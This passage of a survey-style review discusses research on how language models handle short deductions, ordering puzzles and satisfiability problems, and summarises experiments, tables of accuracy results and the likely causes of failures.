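A model may change its answer when someone moves a fact to another place in the list of premises, and compounding cannot explain this. Ariyani, Bouraoui and colleagues (2025), in *There's No Such Thing as Simple Reasoning for LLMs*, found this in models they had fine-tuned on 100,000 very short deductions. The models had to judge, without writing out any steps, whether a given statement followed from a list of 2 to 50 premises. Each premise was either a single fact, such as "Alice is not timid", or two facts joined by "or". No problem needed more than three inference steps, and some needed none because the statement was already on the list.

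On new problems made the same way, all eight fine-tuned models scored at least 94%. Ariyani and colleagues then used two other methods of generating problems, both from the work of Zhang and colleagues described earlier. These produced only single facts and rules of the form "if p, then q", which is the same as "not p or q" and so was not new to the models. The scores on three-step problems nevertheless diverged:

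| Fine-tuned model | Same method as in training | "Rule priority" method | "Label priority" method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97.6% | 97.2% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 96.4% | 94.0% | 73.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.2% | 85.6% | 68.8% |

A guess would be right half the time, so the smallest of these models lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. The researchers traced the drop to two features of the lists. Some "label priority" problems repeated a premise, and both new methods put all single facts at the end, whereas the training problems scattered them.

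Repeating or reordering premises doesn't change what follows from them, but both affected the models' answers. Adding up to ten copies of existing premises made even Llama-3.1-8B, which had looked robust, less accurate. Moving all single facts to the start of the list lowered its accuracy by up to 14 percentage points.

Retraining helped only partly. After training on lists with repeated premises, the model handled such lists better, but the repetition still lowered its accuracy on "label priority" problems. Training on lists with facts in varied positions narrowed the performance gaps between positions, but the score on three-step "label priority" problems fell. Ariyani and colleagues conclude that the models relied on shortcuts, features of the training problems that usually went with the right answer.

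This conclusion applies to small models that answer immediately. o3-mini, which reasons in writing and had no special training for the task, scored between 98% and 100% at every depth on all three kinds of problem. But DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which also writes a long chain of thought, scored between 48% and 64% on the three-step problems. Sathish later fine-tuned this model for *Pramana*, so a weakness in short deductions could have existed before that training, although the lists of premises here were often much longer than the ones in *Pramana*.

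### Single rules of deduction

In *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models*, Hsiao and Dutta (2025) tested much smaller models on problems that each involved a single rule. They fine-tuned six models with at most 355 million parameters on 1,800 short written proofs covering six rules of deduction. Afterwards, all six scored above 90% on four of the rules, including "implication elimination".

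The term "elimination" here comes from formal logic, not from elimination puzzles. In logic, an elimination rule derives a conclusion from a compound statement. Implication elimination, or modus ponens, derives Q from "if P, then Q" and P. In one of the problems, the model must prove that Wren is transparent, given that sterpuses are transparent and that Wren is a sterpus. This is one step in a chain of deduction, so a high score on the rule does not show that a model can cross out options in a grid.

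The other three successful rules are about as simple: joining two facts with "and", taking one fact from such a pair, and weakening a fact by adding "or" and any other statement. Results on the remaining two rules varied widely between models. For proof by cases, fine-tuning raised one 270-million-parameter model from 41% to 66% but lowered a closely related one from 30% to 4%. For proof by contradiction, one model with 135 million parameters rose from 3% to 42% and another fell from 3% to 0%.

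Both of the difficult rules require assumptions. Proof by cases assumes each alternative in turn, and proof by contradiction assumes the opposite of what the solver wants to prove. The need for assumptions also separates satisfiability from simple elimination. But these proofs are also longer, and Hsiao and Dutta limited the output to 256 tokens, so the experiment does not show whether the assumptions or the length caused the failures.

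### Deep problems and broad problems

Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, found that writing out steps sometimes hurts a model's performance on problems that require many steps, where it ought to help most. They built PITA, a set of more than 23 million logical statements with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. For each statement, a model had to decide whether it is true whatever values its variables take. Some models learned to write out a proof before answering, and others learned to answer directly. Both groups trained on statements whose proofs were no longer than the median and were tested on statements with longer proofs, to measure length generalisation.

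Tong and colleagues describe each family of statements by its depth and breadth. Depth is the number of distinct stages in a proof, including dead ends that the proof search abandoned. Breadth is the number of different statements of a given size, counting statements that differ only in their variables' names as the same. The title compares broad, shallow families to a round loaf and narrow, deep ones to a baguette.

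| Family | Shape | Usually better on longer proofs |
|---|---|---|
| All kinds of statements | Broad and shallow | Proof first |
| Statements using only "if … then" | Broad and shallow | Proof first |
| Does a given statement occur in a list joined by "or"? | Narrow | Direct answer |
| Can all the pigeons have a hole of their own? | Narrow and very deep | Direct answer |

The pigeon problems are based on the fact that if there are more pigeons than holes, some hole must hold at least two pigeons. This is obvious, but the length of a formal proof can grow exponentially with the number of pigeons. On these problems, a model with 7 billion parameters did up to 50 percentage points better when it answered directly. The same pattern appeared in the Qwen2.5-Coder, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families.

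The models that wrote proofs generally made fewer wrong judgements, but on deep problems they often failed to finish the proof and so gave no answer. These failures resemble the cut-off answers in *Pramana* and show that written steps can improve the reasoning while lowering the score.

The advantage of direct answers does not mean that those models reasoned deeply inside, because a problem with a long proof may have an answer that is easy to find. In the third family, a model only needs to look for the given statement in the list, while a proof must go through the list one item at a time. In the fourth, comparing the number of pigeons with the number of holes may often be enough. Written proofs were most useful where the statements were too varied for a single shortcut.

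Tong and colleagues reproduced the pattern in a simpler task that they could analyse mathematically. They arranged symbols in B separate chains of D symbols, each symbol implying the next, and trained one-layer transformers to judge whether one symbol implies another. The test pairs were further apart than any in training. As the number of chains grew, the accuracy of direct answers on these pairs fell in proportion to 1/B², while models that first listed a whole chain stayed accurate.

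Longer chains favoured direct answers. To learn chains twice as long, a model that answered directly had to be twice as wide, but one that listed the chain had to be four times as wide, because the relevant symbol was harder to pick out from a longer list. However, a model could answer without following any implications, just by learning which symbols belong together, because the two symbols in every "no" pair came from different chains. A test of orderings has to include reversed pairs to rule this out.

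These models all learned from fixed, correct proofs. Reasoning models trained by reinforcement learning can find their own ways to write steps, including shorter ones, so they may not share the weakness on deep problems.

### Misreading and recall

Some failures on altered puzzles may have little to do with deduction, because a model may misread the new version or recall the solution to the familiar one. The Mystery-Zebra results show signs of both. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini filled in nearly the whole grid of the original Einstein puzzle correctly, but scored close to the 20% expected from random placement when Beyer and Reed replaced the contents of all five categories. When only some categories were new, R1 filled in the unchanged rows perfectly and made its mistakes in the changed ones. This pattern suggests recall, because the rows depend on one another when the solution is deduced.

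The rewording also made the clues ambiguous. Beyer and Reed changed "immediately to the right of" to "to the right of", and "lives next to" to "is on the left or right of". They still meant adjacent houses but did not specify this in the prompt. On a looser reading, a clue that one person is on the left or right of another means only that they live in different houses, and the puzzle no longer has a unique solution. Beyer and Reed counted these looser readings as errors, and the GPT models often made them. A model could ignore the ambiguity if it remembered the original solution, but not if it faced new names. The fall to chance level therefore reflects both the loss of a remembered answer and a less clear question.

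Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, tested recall more directly by changing a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious. They call the results "unpuzzles". One original puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both change to the third colour, and the task is to decide whether all of them can end up the same colour. They can't, but proving this takes some thought. The unpuzzle starts with 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple one can meet a yellow one and all become maroon.

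Every model did worse on the unpuzzles, the easy versions of the original puzzles. GPT-4o fell from 75.3% on the originals to 19.6%, o1 from 86.7% to 59.8%, and o3 from 87.6% to 74.2%. On 31 of the 97 unpuzzles, GPT-4o answered wrongly with reasoning that almost exactly matched the solution to the original, and o1 did so on 22. The unpuzzles require almost no deduction, so longer or harder deductions cannot have caused these failures.

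For 64 of the puzzles, Malek and colleagues also wrote a third version with the easy logic of the unpuzzle but a different story, such as football fans who change teams instead of chameleons that change colour. If recall of the original causes the errors, this version should be easier than the unpuzzle, and it was for every model:

| Model | Original | Unpuzzle | Unpuzzle with a new story |
|---|---|---|---|
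| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |

A failure on an altered famous puzzle is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot perform the deduction. However, recall does not explain all the failures, since the models still missed between 20% and 48% of the questions meant to be obvious when the story was new. It also does not explain the results of Ariyani and colleagues, whose computer-generated problems had no famous original to remember.

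## Ordering puzzles

A model can compare the sizes of familiar things from memory, but it needs the clues to answer an ordering question about invented people. Recalling sizes and chaining clues produce different patterns of errors, which researchers can detect by varying how far apart the two items are in the order, known as their symbolic distance.

### Two ways to compare two items

A solver that has learned an ordering can store each item's position on a line and answer by comparing two positions. Russin and colleagues call this the geometric strategy. Learning the positions takes many examples, but afterwards every comparison takes a single step. In their algebraic strategy, the solver starts from one item and follows the comparisons in the prompt until it reaches the other. This works for items the solver has never seen, but it takes more steps when the items are further apart.

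Stored positions are not exact. Suppose that neighbouring items stand Δ apart, and that the solver reads each position with a random, normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. Two items d places apart then have a true difference of dΔ. The two errors have a combined variance of 2σ², so the measured difference has a standard deviation of √2σ. The answer is correct when the measured difference has the right sign, and the probability of this is

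Φ(dΔ / (√2σ)),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. Accuracy therefore rises with distance. Russin and colleagues use a slightly simpler version, with a single error on the difference and no √2.

For a solver who chains comparisons, accuracy falls with distance. Neighbours take no inference, because a clue states the answer, and a pair d places apart takes d − 1 inferences. If each one fails with probability e, the compounding-error formula gives a chance of (1 − e)^(d − 1) that the whole chain is sound. A solver who guesses whenever the chain breaks is right with probability ½ + ½(1 − e)^(d − 1). The table sets Δ equal to σ and e to 10%:

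| Distance | Comparing positions | Chaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.76 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 6 | more than 0.99 | 0.80 |

Other error rates would change the numbers but not the direction of either trend.

A solver could also combine the strategies by working out every item's position from the clues and then comparing the positions of the two items in question. Accuracy would rise with the distance between the two items, even for a new ordering. Russin and colleagues expected solvers to avoid this approach because it requires reading all the clues to answer one question.

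Psychologists call the rise in accuracy the symbolic distance effect and have found it in people, monkeys, rats and pigeons. Russin and colleagues know of no nonhuman animal that has shown the opposite trend.

### People and small transformers

Russin and colleagues tested both predictions on 40 people. They first learned which of seven pictured objects a group of aliens preferred, through feedback on 100 questions that only compared neighbours. In one test, participants then answered questions about all pairs of these objects with the clues covered. In another, they saw new objects along with the clues needed to order them.

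As the distance between items grew, participants became more accurate on the learned ordering but less accurate on the new ones. Their response times on new orderings rose from about 5 seconds for neighbours to about 15 seconds for the most distant pair, but stayed between 1.7 and 3.3 seconds on the learned ordering. Only 22 of the 40 participants individually showed both accuracy trends, which is not surprising with 40 questions per test. But 39 took longer over more distant pairs in the new orderings, so response time was the more dependable sign of chaining.

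The researchers also trained ten small transformers from scratch, first to solve many different ordering puzzles with written steps. They then fine-tuned the transformers on one fixed ordering of seven items, using only neighbouring pairs and no written steps. The transformers showed the same two accuracy trends as the human participants, and needed more steps for distant pairs only when the ordering was new.

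This last result depended on what the steps contained. Russin and colleagues trained additional networks on four versions of the written procedure, and in three of them distant pairs needed more steps. In the fourth, each step stated how the starting item compared with the item reached so far, and distant pairs needed slightly fewer steps. The researchers suspect that these networks learned a shortcut. The number of written steps does not always match the number of inferences behind an answer.

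### Language models on familiar and new orderings

Russin and colleagues tested 22 open language models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For familiar orderings, they asked about real quantities, such as the populations of countries or the body mass of animals, and gave no clues. For new orderings, they mainly used 11 common first names, assigned to heights at random, and listed the ten comparisons between neighbours in scrambled order. They asked about each pair in both directions, so a model that always answered "true" would score 50%. They never asked about the two names at either end.

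When the models answered without writing any steps, 15 of 18 became more accurate with distance on familiar orderings and less accurate with distance on new ones. This count leaves out four models that did no better than guessing on the familiar orderings. Of all 22 models, 15 were less accurate on new orderings at distance six than at distance one.

The fall in accuracy alone does not show that the models chained comparisons. A model that could only look up stated comparisons would also show a downward trend, scoring near 100% at distance one and near 50% at every other distance. The models' written reasoning is better evidence. The researchers let each model write up to 1,024 tokens, cut the text off at ten lengths and read an answer at each point. They then found the shortest length at which the model reached 90% of its best accuracy. For 18 of 19 models, this length was greater for new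 orderings than for familiar ones and grew with distance on the new ones.

They also counted the inferences that two of the models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, wrote down. By 512 tokens, both had produced on average at least 90% of the inferences required at every distance, so at least some of the extra tokens for distant pairs went into longer chains of inference. A tight limit on output length will therefore lower scores on distant pairs first, which a tester may mistake for an inability to order things.

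### Separate parts of the network

If the two strategies are distinct, damaging one should leave the other working. Russin and colleagues tested this on Qwen3-32B. A transformer represents each word as a long list of numbers, and they found the direction in these numbers that best tracked an item's rank in a familiar ordering. Erasing that direction at every layer made the model worse at familiar comparisons without clues but did not reduce its accuracy after written reasoning.

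The researchers then disabled 32 of the model's 4,096 attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words the model draws information from. They chose the heads that had attended most to the relevant clues during reasoning. This time, accuracy after reasoning fell, while familiar comparisons were nearly unaffected. Erasing a random direction or disabling 32 random heads had little effect. Disabling two of the 32 heads in the small transformers produced the same pattern.

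These interventions are stronger evidence than the accuracy trends because they test the suspected cause by changing it. But the rank direction does not fully control Qwen3-32B's answers. Inverting it in the small transformers pushed accuracy below 50% and reversed the distance effect, as expected if those models read positions from that direction alone. Inverting it in Qwen3-32B did neither, so that model probably stores information about rank in other ways too.

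### When the clues contradict stored knowledge

With familiar items and a list of clues, a model can use either strategy, and the two may give different answers. Russin and colleagues gave the language models clues that matched the real order, reversed it or shuffled it, and prompted them to rely only on the comparisons given. In one reversed list, New Mexico was more populous than California.

In 81 of 110 combinations of model and quantity, direct answers were more accurate when the clues matched the familiar ordering than when they reversed it. Models that were better at a familiar ordering without clues tended to do worse when the clues reversed it. Accuracy on reversed clues rose with the budget for written reasoning in 98 of the 110 combinations. In 89 of them, the full budget raised accuracy by at least 10 percentage points over a direct answer.

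A model can also use stored knowledge in its written steps. In one example with reversed clues, Qwen2.5-32B was asked whether New York was more populous than Alabama. It built two correct chains but joined them with "Texas > Kansas", which is true in reality but was not on the list. It wrote that its chain formed a loop, but still gave the wrong answer.

Qwen3-32B's errors had a different cause. At distance four on reversed US states, it gave seven wrong answers. In six of them, its reasoning had not ended by 1,024 tokens. In the seventh, the reasoning reached the right conclusion, but the answer the researchers read out afterwards did not match it.

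People have similar difficulties. In a second experiment, 99 participants read eight statements about the weights of nine animals and answered questions based on them. When the statements were true, accuracy rose with the distance between two animals in the order, and the median response took 1.9 seconds. When the statements were shuffled, accuracy fell with distance and the median response took 10.3 seconds. For pairs at least two places apart in the shuffled lists, participants scored 83 to 87% when the correct answer matched the animals' real weights and 56 to 61% when it did not.

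Liu, Prior and colleagues (2025) used *ReCogLab*, a program that generates reasoning puzzles to specification, to test eight language models from around 2024, including GPT-4o. The size-comparison puzzles used everyday objects in their true order, everyday objects in reversed order, or random strings such as "3x0Bn". Models scored highest on the true order, lower on random strings, and lowest on the reversed order, where some did worse than guessing. Stored knowledge helped when it matched the clues and hurt when it contradicted them. A test with real objects in their true order therefore overstates how well a model can use clues, and a test with reversed objects understates it.

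### How neighbouring pairs can fix a whole ordering

A network can learn usable positions for items in an ordering from neighbouring pairs alone. Singh (2026), in *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, studied this by training a one-layer transformer only on neighbours from a hidden ordering of 10, 15 or 20 items, then testing it on all the other pairs.

Singh's explanation relies on weight decay, a common training setting that keeps shrinking a network's numbers. Among solutions that fit the training pairs equally well, weight decay favours the one with the smallest numbers. Suppose that the network represents each item i as a vector and reads a score sᵢ from it along one fixed direction. Training on neighbours requires each score to exceed the previous one by at least some margin γ:

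sᵢ₊₁ − sᵢ ≥ γ.

The preferred solution meets these conditions with the smallest possible sum of squared vector lengths. Any part of a vector that points away from the fixed direction adds length without affecting a comparison, so the preferred solution has no such parts and all items lie on a line. If a gap were wider than γ, moving the items on its two sides closer together would reduce the total, so every gap equals γ. The total is smallest when the line is centred on zero, which gives

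sᵢ = γ(i − (N − 1)/2)

for N items numbered from 0 to N − 1. Four items have scores of −1.5γ, −0.5γ, 0.5γ and 1.5γ. Items d places apart differ by dγ, so the network separates distant pairs more clearly than the neighbours it trained on. The distance effect follows without any chaining.

In a network trained on 15 items, the correlation between an item's position on the main axis and its true rank was 0.96. Even when the network answered every pair correctly, its confidence grew with the distance between the two items.

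However, the end items lay slightly further out than the equal spacing the formula predicts, and the middle items were closer together. This matches a known end effect in people and animals, who judge pairs more reliably when one item is at an end of the ordering. Singh attributes the stretching to end items having one neighbour instead of two, but the conditions above already include that fact and still lead to equal gaps.

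A more likely reason is that real training has no fixed margin and keeps rewarding wider gaps, though by less and less. Widening the middle gap pushes half of the items away from the centre, while widening an end gap pushes out only one. Weight decay therefore penalises widening an end gap less, so the end gaps grow wider.

The network learned the training pairs almost immediately. Its accuracy on distant pairs improved later, as the items settled onto a line, but both this accuracy and the linear arrangement also declined as training continued. Singh reports all results from the point where accuracy on distant pairs peaked, so they show the network at its best. The minimum-norm argument describes the preferred solution, not the course of training, so it does not explain the decline. A model fine-tuned on ordered pairs can score perfectly on those pairs without having learned the ordering,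 and the result may also depend on when training stops.

Singh found traces of similar lines in the pretrained model Qwen2.5-1.5B. Position along one axis correlated with rank at about 0.81 for the digits 0 to 9, but only 0.41 for the months, which form a cycle and so don't fit on a line. Digits, months and size words each had a separate axis, so this model had no general direction for order that it could apply to new items. These findings are only correlations, because Singh did not run interventions like those on Qwen3-32B.

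### Learning an ordering in the weights or from the prompt

A network that gets its ordering from the prompt may generalise differently from one that learns the ordering during training, even if both train on the same kind of pairs. *Relational reasoning and inductive bias in transformers and large language models* (Geerts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two cases in small two-layer transformers. The items were seven images of handwritten characters, and the training questions were all about items next to each other in the ordering.

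In the first case, the ordering stayed the same throughout training and the rest of the prompt was irrelevant, so the network had to store the ordering in its weights. Its accuracy on distant pairs was then above chance and rose with the distance between the two items.

In the second case, every prompt had a new ordering and listed all comparisons between neighbours, so memorising one ordering did not help. The network learned to find the listed pair that matched the question and copy its answer, which worked for every training question. On distant pairs, it performed at chance unless the pair included an end item. An end item appeared with only one other item in the prompt, so the network could recognise it and guess the answer.

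End items can make average accuracy by distance misleading. With seven items, every pair five or six places apart includes an end item, compared with two of the five pairs at distance two. A network that only recognises end items would therefore seem to show a distance effect. Russin and colleagues avoided this by never asking about the end items.

The copying network could have learned transitive inference with different training. When Geerts and colleagues included distant pairs among the training questions, the same kind of network learned to answer them from the prompt, and its accuracy neither rose nor fell with distance. Networks first trained to fit linear relationships between numbers in the prompt could also order new items, and their accuracy rose with distance. Accuracy that rises with distance is therefore a sign that a model compares positions, but not that it stored those positions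 in its weights.

Performance also depends on how evenly training covers different orderings. Russin and colleagues trained small transformers on 100 orderings of the same items and varied how often each one appeared. When a few orderings dominated, the networks did well on familiar orderings and poorly on new ones. When all were equally common, the reverse happened. Between these extremes, the same network could do well on both familiar and new orderings.

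Geerts and colleagues also tried to influence the strategy of seven language models by prompting them to imagine the items either on a number line or on a circle. The models could answer only "yes" or "no". Every model except the smallest, Gemma 1B, was more accurate with the number line, and the difference was larger when the clues conflicted with real-world knowledge. Some of the difference may come from the circle lowering accuracy, since it is a misleading picture of an ordering.

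### Clue order, extra items and filler text

The order of the clues can change how hard a puzzle is, even when the items and the question stay the same. Liu and colleagues presented the clues of a comparison puzzle in the order of the chain of comparisons, in the opposite order or at random. Nearly all the models did worse with random order, and even the opposite order was better than random. In both sorted versions, consecutive clues share an item, so a solver can find the next link in the adjacent clue. When the clues are scrambled, it has to search the list at every step.

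Adding items makes the list longer and can also make the chain longer. To separate these effects, Liu and colleagues used a related task about friendships, in which a message passes from friend to friend and the model must count the links on the shortest route. They lengthened the prompt by adding people, irrelevant sentences about the people already there, or passages from old novels. All three lowered accuracy, but adding people lowered it by far the most. For Gemini Pro, the passages from novels stopped making a difference beyond a certain length.

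The number of links between two people mattered more than the number of people in the network. Questions about direct friends, which only require finding one sentence, stayed easy in networks of every size. With ten people, most models did well at any distance, but in larger networks they were reliable only up to about six links. This limit may not apply to orderings, because the models date from around 2024 and friendships, unlike orderings, have no direction.

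Two other errors have little to do with distance. When a puzzle allowed "unknown" as an answer, the models wrongly chose it more often when the correct answer was "no" than when it was "yes", although the two questions are equally hard. When Liu and colleagues asked whether a list of comparisons was consistent, GPT-4o accepted 26.7% of the contradictory lists but rejected only 2.9% of the consistent ones.

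### Which ordering failures these results explain

A single score for ordering puzzles mixes several kinds of error, which a tester can tell apart by varying the items, the distance and the clues:

| Pattern of errors | Likely cause | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar items, mostly close pairs | Imprecise learned positions | Supply the clues and allow written steps |
| New items, more errors at greater distances | Long chains or too little room to write | Raise the output limit |
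| New items, stated pairs right and all others near 50% | Copying of stated comparisons | Leave out end items and compare distances two and above |
| Errors where the clues contradict reality | Interference from stored knowledge | Replace the items with invented names |
| More errors when the clues are scrambled | Difficulty finding the next clue | Sort the clues along the chain |

None of these causes is a general inability to handle order, and they give little reason to expect failure on a puzzle as small as the one in *Pramana*. Any two of its four people are at most three places apart, so comparing them takes at most two inferences, and the names carry no information about the answer. A model that had learned only to copy clues could still fail, but a missing template field remains the simpler explanation for the 8B model's score of zero.

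Correct answers need the same scrutiny, because a model that orders countries by population or animals by weight may have relied on what it learned about them in training and ignored the clues. Its score is therefore not evidence that it can chain comparisons. Testing for chaining requires new items in a random order and questions about pairs that no clue compares directly. If a model answers all of these correctly, its strategy can't be identified from accuracy, but it can still be inferred from how much reasoning the model needs as the two items get further apart in the order.

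## Satisfiability problems of growing size and difficulty

Adding people to an ordering puzzle makes it both harder and longer, so either may cause a lower score. Random satisfiability problems help separate the two. As a random formula gains clauses, its text keeps getting longer, but it first becomes harder to solve and then easier again. A model that struggled only with length would keep getting worse even as the problems became easier.

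### The threshold in random 3-SAT

To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program picks three variables for each clause and negates each one with probability one half. The clause density is the number of clauses divided by the number of variables, so a formula with 10 variables and 43 clauses has density 4.3.

A clause with three entries fails for only one of the eight combinations of its variables' values. A random assignment therefore satisfies one clause with probability 7/8 and all m clauses with probability (7/8)^m. With n variables there are 2^n assignments, so the average number of solutions is 2^n × (7/8)^m. For 10 variables this gives:

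| Clauses | Density | Chance that a random assignment works | Average number of solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 6.9% | 71 |
| 43 | 4.3 | 0.32% | 3.3 |
| 80 | 8 | 0.002% | 0.02 |

The average number of solutions drops below one at a density of ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, whatever the number of variables. Large formulas above that density almost never have a solution. However, large formulas change abruptly from almost all satisfiable to almost all unsatisfiable at a lower density, about 4.26. Between the two densities, a few formulas with many solutions keep the average above one even though most have none. With ten variables, the change from satisfiable to unsatisfiable is gradual.

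Formulas are hardest to solve near the threshold. Well below it, a solver soon finds one of the many solutions. Well above it, contradictions appear after a few assumptions, and each one rules out a large share of the assignments. Near the threshold, solutions are rare and contradictions appear late. When Zhang and colleagues ran the standard solver MiniSat on formulas with 75 variables, the median number of assumptions peaked near 4.26 clauses per variable.

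An experimenter can make these problems much harder or easier with little change to the text. Every clause has the same form, and near the threshold two formulas of equal length may have different answers. Further from the threshold, the number of clauses is almost enough to predict the answer, so a model could do well on yes-or-no questions there without reasoning.

### Accuracy on both sides of the threshold

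*Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (Hazra, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) compared DeepSeek-R1 with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 on about 5,000 random formulas with at most 10 variables and 110 clauses. As in the group's 2024 study, the models received each formula either as a puzzle about ordering food or as a list of numbers, in which [-9, 10, -7] stands for the clause (not x₉ or x₁₀ or not x₇). The decision task again required a yes or no, and the search task a working assignment.

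In the search task with food puzzles, all five models did well at low densities, badly around the threshold and better again at high densities. Every model except R1 fell to about 10% accuracy in what Hazra and colleagues call the hard region, the range of densities in which both satisfiable and unsatisfiable formulas occur. Three worked examples in the prompt did not help. R1's accuracy also fell there, but it was still higher than the other models' accuracy in the easy regions. Results on the decision task were similar.

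A score of 10% is well below the 50% that a model would get by always answering "unsatisfiable" when half of the formulas are unsatisfiable. The four models must often have given assignments that did not satisfy the formulas, which fits a general tendency to answer "satisfiable".

The researchers also calculated the share of all assignments that satisfy each satisfiable formula. The four models did better when this share was larger, in both the easy and the hard regions. So would a solver that tried a few assignments at random. Ten tries would find a solution about half the time if 7% of assignments worked, but only 3% of the time if 0.3% did. R1's accuracy stayed about the same regardless of the share, as one would expect from a systematic search.

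Two easier kinds of formula, 2-SAT and 1–3 Horn-SAT, gave a useful comparison. In 1–3 Horn-SAT, every clause has one or three entries, and at most one of them is not negated. For example, the clause (not p or not q or r) is the rule "if p and q, then r". Unit propagation solves Horn formulas without assuming any values, so solving them is a form of chained deduction.

R1 was almost perfect on both 2-SAT and Horn-SAT. The other models' accuracy dipped near the 2-SAT threshold (a density of 1) and showed no clear pattern on Horn-SAT. About 84% of the formulas in these two collections were unsatisfiable, so a high average score is not impressive by itself. The absence of any dip in R1's scores is stronger evidence that it could solve these problems. R1 began to struggle on 3-SAT, where a solver may have to make assumptions and take them back.

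Most of the difficulty lay in solving the formulas, not in reading the puzzles. Hazra and colleagues measured nearly 100% accuracy at all densities when GPT-4 Turbo only translated food puzzles into formulas and MiniSat solved the formulas.

### Search in the written reasoning

Hazra and colleagues also annotated the models' written reasoning. One of their examples is a formula with 10 variables and 30 clauses, a density of 3. It is satisfied when x₇ is true and all the other variables are false. GPT-4o and R1 both classified it as unsatisfiable, but their reasoning was very different.

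GPT-4o went through the clauses once, choosing a value whenever a clause needed one. At the 18th clause, (not x₁₀ or x₅ or x₄), its earlier choices had made all three entries false, and it concluded that there was no solution without reconsidering any of those choices. Changing only the first choice, x₁₀, from true to false would have led to a working assignment.

R1 followed the steps of DPLL, the standard solver procedure. It first looked for clauses with a single entry, then for variables that always appear with the same sign, then for variables that appear often. It assumed values and worked out their consequences until x₁ had to be both true and false. It traced the contradiction to its assumption that x₆ was true, went back and set x₆ to false.

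R1 carried them out unreliably. After one backtrack, it still used a value of x₃ that it should have discarded. In another branch, it had made x₁₀ and x₄ false, as in the solution above, but then inferred from the 18th clause that x₅ must be true. The clause already held because x₁₀ was false, so the inference was wrong and excluded that solution. R1 eventually gave up with parts of the search unexplored. In other cases, it overlooked a clause, considering only 47 of the 48.

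This is good evidence that R1's text contained real search, because the contradictions determined where it went next. Accuracy also stayed flat as the share of working assignments changed, which is independent support. But the analysis is qualitative and does not show how often R1 searched correctly. R1's search was less orderly on the food puzzles, and in one case it offered an order for a puzzle that had no solution. Hazra and colleagues conclude that R1's ability still depended on familiar formats. They suspect that all the models were trained on satisfiability problems, because the models readily used terms such as DPLL, though the test formulas were new.

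R1 and V3 have the same architecture, so the large gap between them must come from R1's further training and the longer reasoning it produced. Accuracy on the food puzzles also generally rose with model size, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, among the Qwen models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs.

### Five tasks and four notations

A model can fail on a satisfiability problem because of what the question asks or how the formula is written. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) varied both in *SATQuest*. Their five tasks are easiest to compare on the four-clause example from the first section: (a or b), (a or not b), (not a or c), (not a or not c).

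| Task | Answer for the example |
|---|---|
| Decide whether the formula is satisfiable | No |
| Find a working assignment | None exists (the test uses satisfiable formulas here) |
| Satisfy as many clauses as possible | Any assignment, since each satisfies exactly three |
| Find a minimal set of clauses whose removal makes the formula satisfiable | Any one clause |
| Find a minimal set of clauses that cannot all hold | All four clauses |

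Each formula came in four versions. One used mathematical symbols, and another used DIMACS, the lists of numbers that solvers take as input. The third was a story about friends who are happy if they get at least one cookie they like. The fourth reversed the story, so that a friend is unhappy only if a whole combination of cookies is served.

The test had 140 pairs of formulas, with one satisfiable and one unsatisfiable formula in each pair. The formulas had 3 to 16 variables and four times as many clauses as variables. A decision counted as correct only if the model judged both formulas in the pair correctly, so random guessing would score 25%. Averaged over all tasks and notations, o3-mini scored 56%, R1 42% and GPT-4.1 38%, while small models such as Qwen2.5-7B stayed below 10%. Models generally did best at deciding satisfiability and finding an assignment, and worst on the last two tasks.

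Zhao and colleagues measured difficulty by the number of assumptions that a standard solver made. As this number rose, accuracy fell and the models' answers generally became longer, though o3-mini wrote less for the hardest problems on the last two tasks. The formulas also grew from 12 clauses to 64, so this result does not separate the effect of difficulty from that of formula length, whereas a change in density does. Because the clauses vary in length, a density of 4 does not put these formulas near the 3-SAT threshold.

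In a separate check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the reasoning errors in responses by o3-mini, R1 and Alibaba's QwQ-32B to 80 problems, and a human expert checked a tenth of the labels. The share of responses labelled as having fabricated steps or invented rules rose from 10–66% on the easiest problems to 69–100% on the hardest. Part of this rise may reflect a different mix of tasks, because the check pooled four of them. The label also covers wrongly asserting that a clause holds, which could be an ordinary mistake.

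All models did best when the formulas were written in mathematical symbols. R1's accuracy at finding an assignment was 9 percentage points lower when the same formulas were in DIMACS. In one solution, it mistook "or" for "and", reading a clause with the entries -5 and -1 as requiring both variables to be false. Such a misreading can make an otherwise sound search fail.

The researchers then trained Qwen2.5-14B by reinforcement learning, mainly rewarding correct answers, on formulas with at most 8 variables. The table gives its accuracy in percent on the test formulas, averaged over eight runs:

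| Training | Finding an assignment, symbols | Finding an assignment, story | Most clauses, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.9 | 4.4 | 12.9 |
| Finding an assignment, symbols | 70.8 | 0.6 | 17.1 |
| Finding an assignment, story | 12.0 | 11.3 | 14.2 |
| Most clauses, symbols | 41.5 | 1.3 | 46.3 |
| Finding an assignment, both notations | 64.4 | 10.5 | 22.0 |

Training on small formulas raised the score in the first row to 71%, so the low score before training may not reflect an inability to solve satisfiability problems. In the same experiment with a 7-billion-parameter model, the gains extended to formulas larger than any in training. Yet the model trained with symbols did worse than before on the cookie stories, although the underlying problems were the same, so what it had learned depended on the notation.

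### Satisfiability in ordinary sentences

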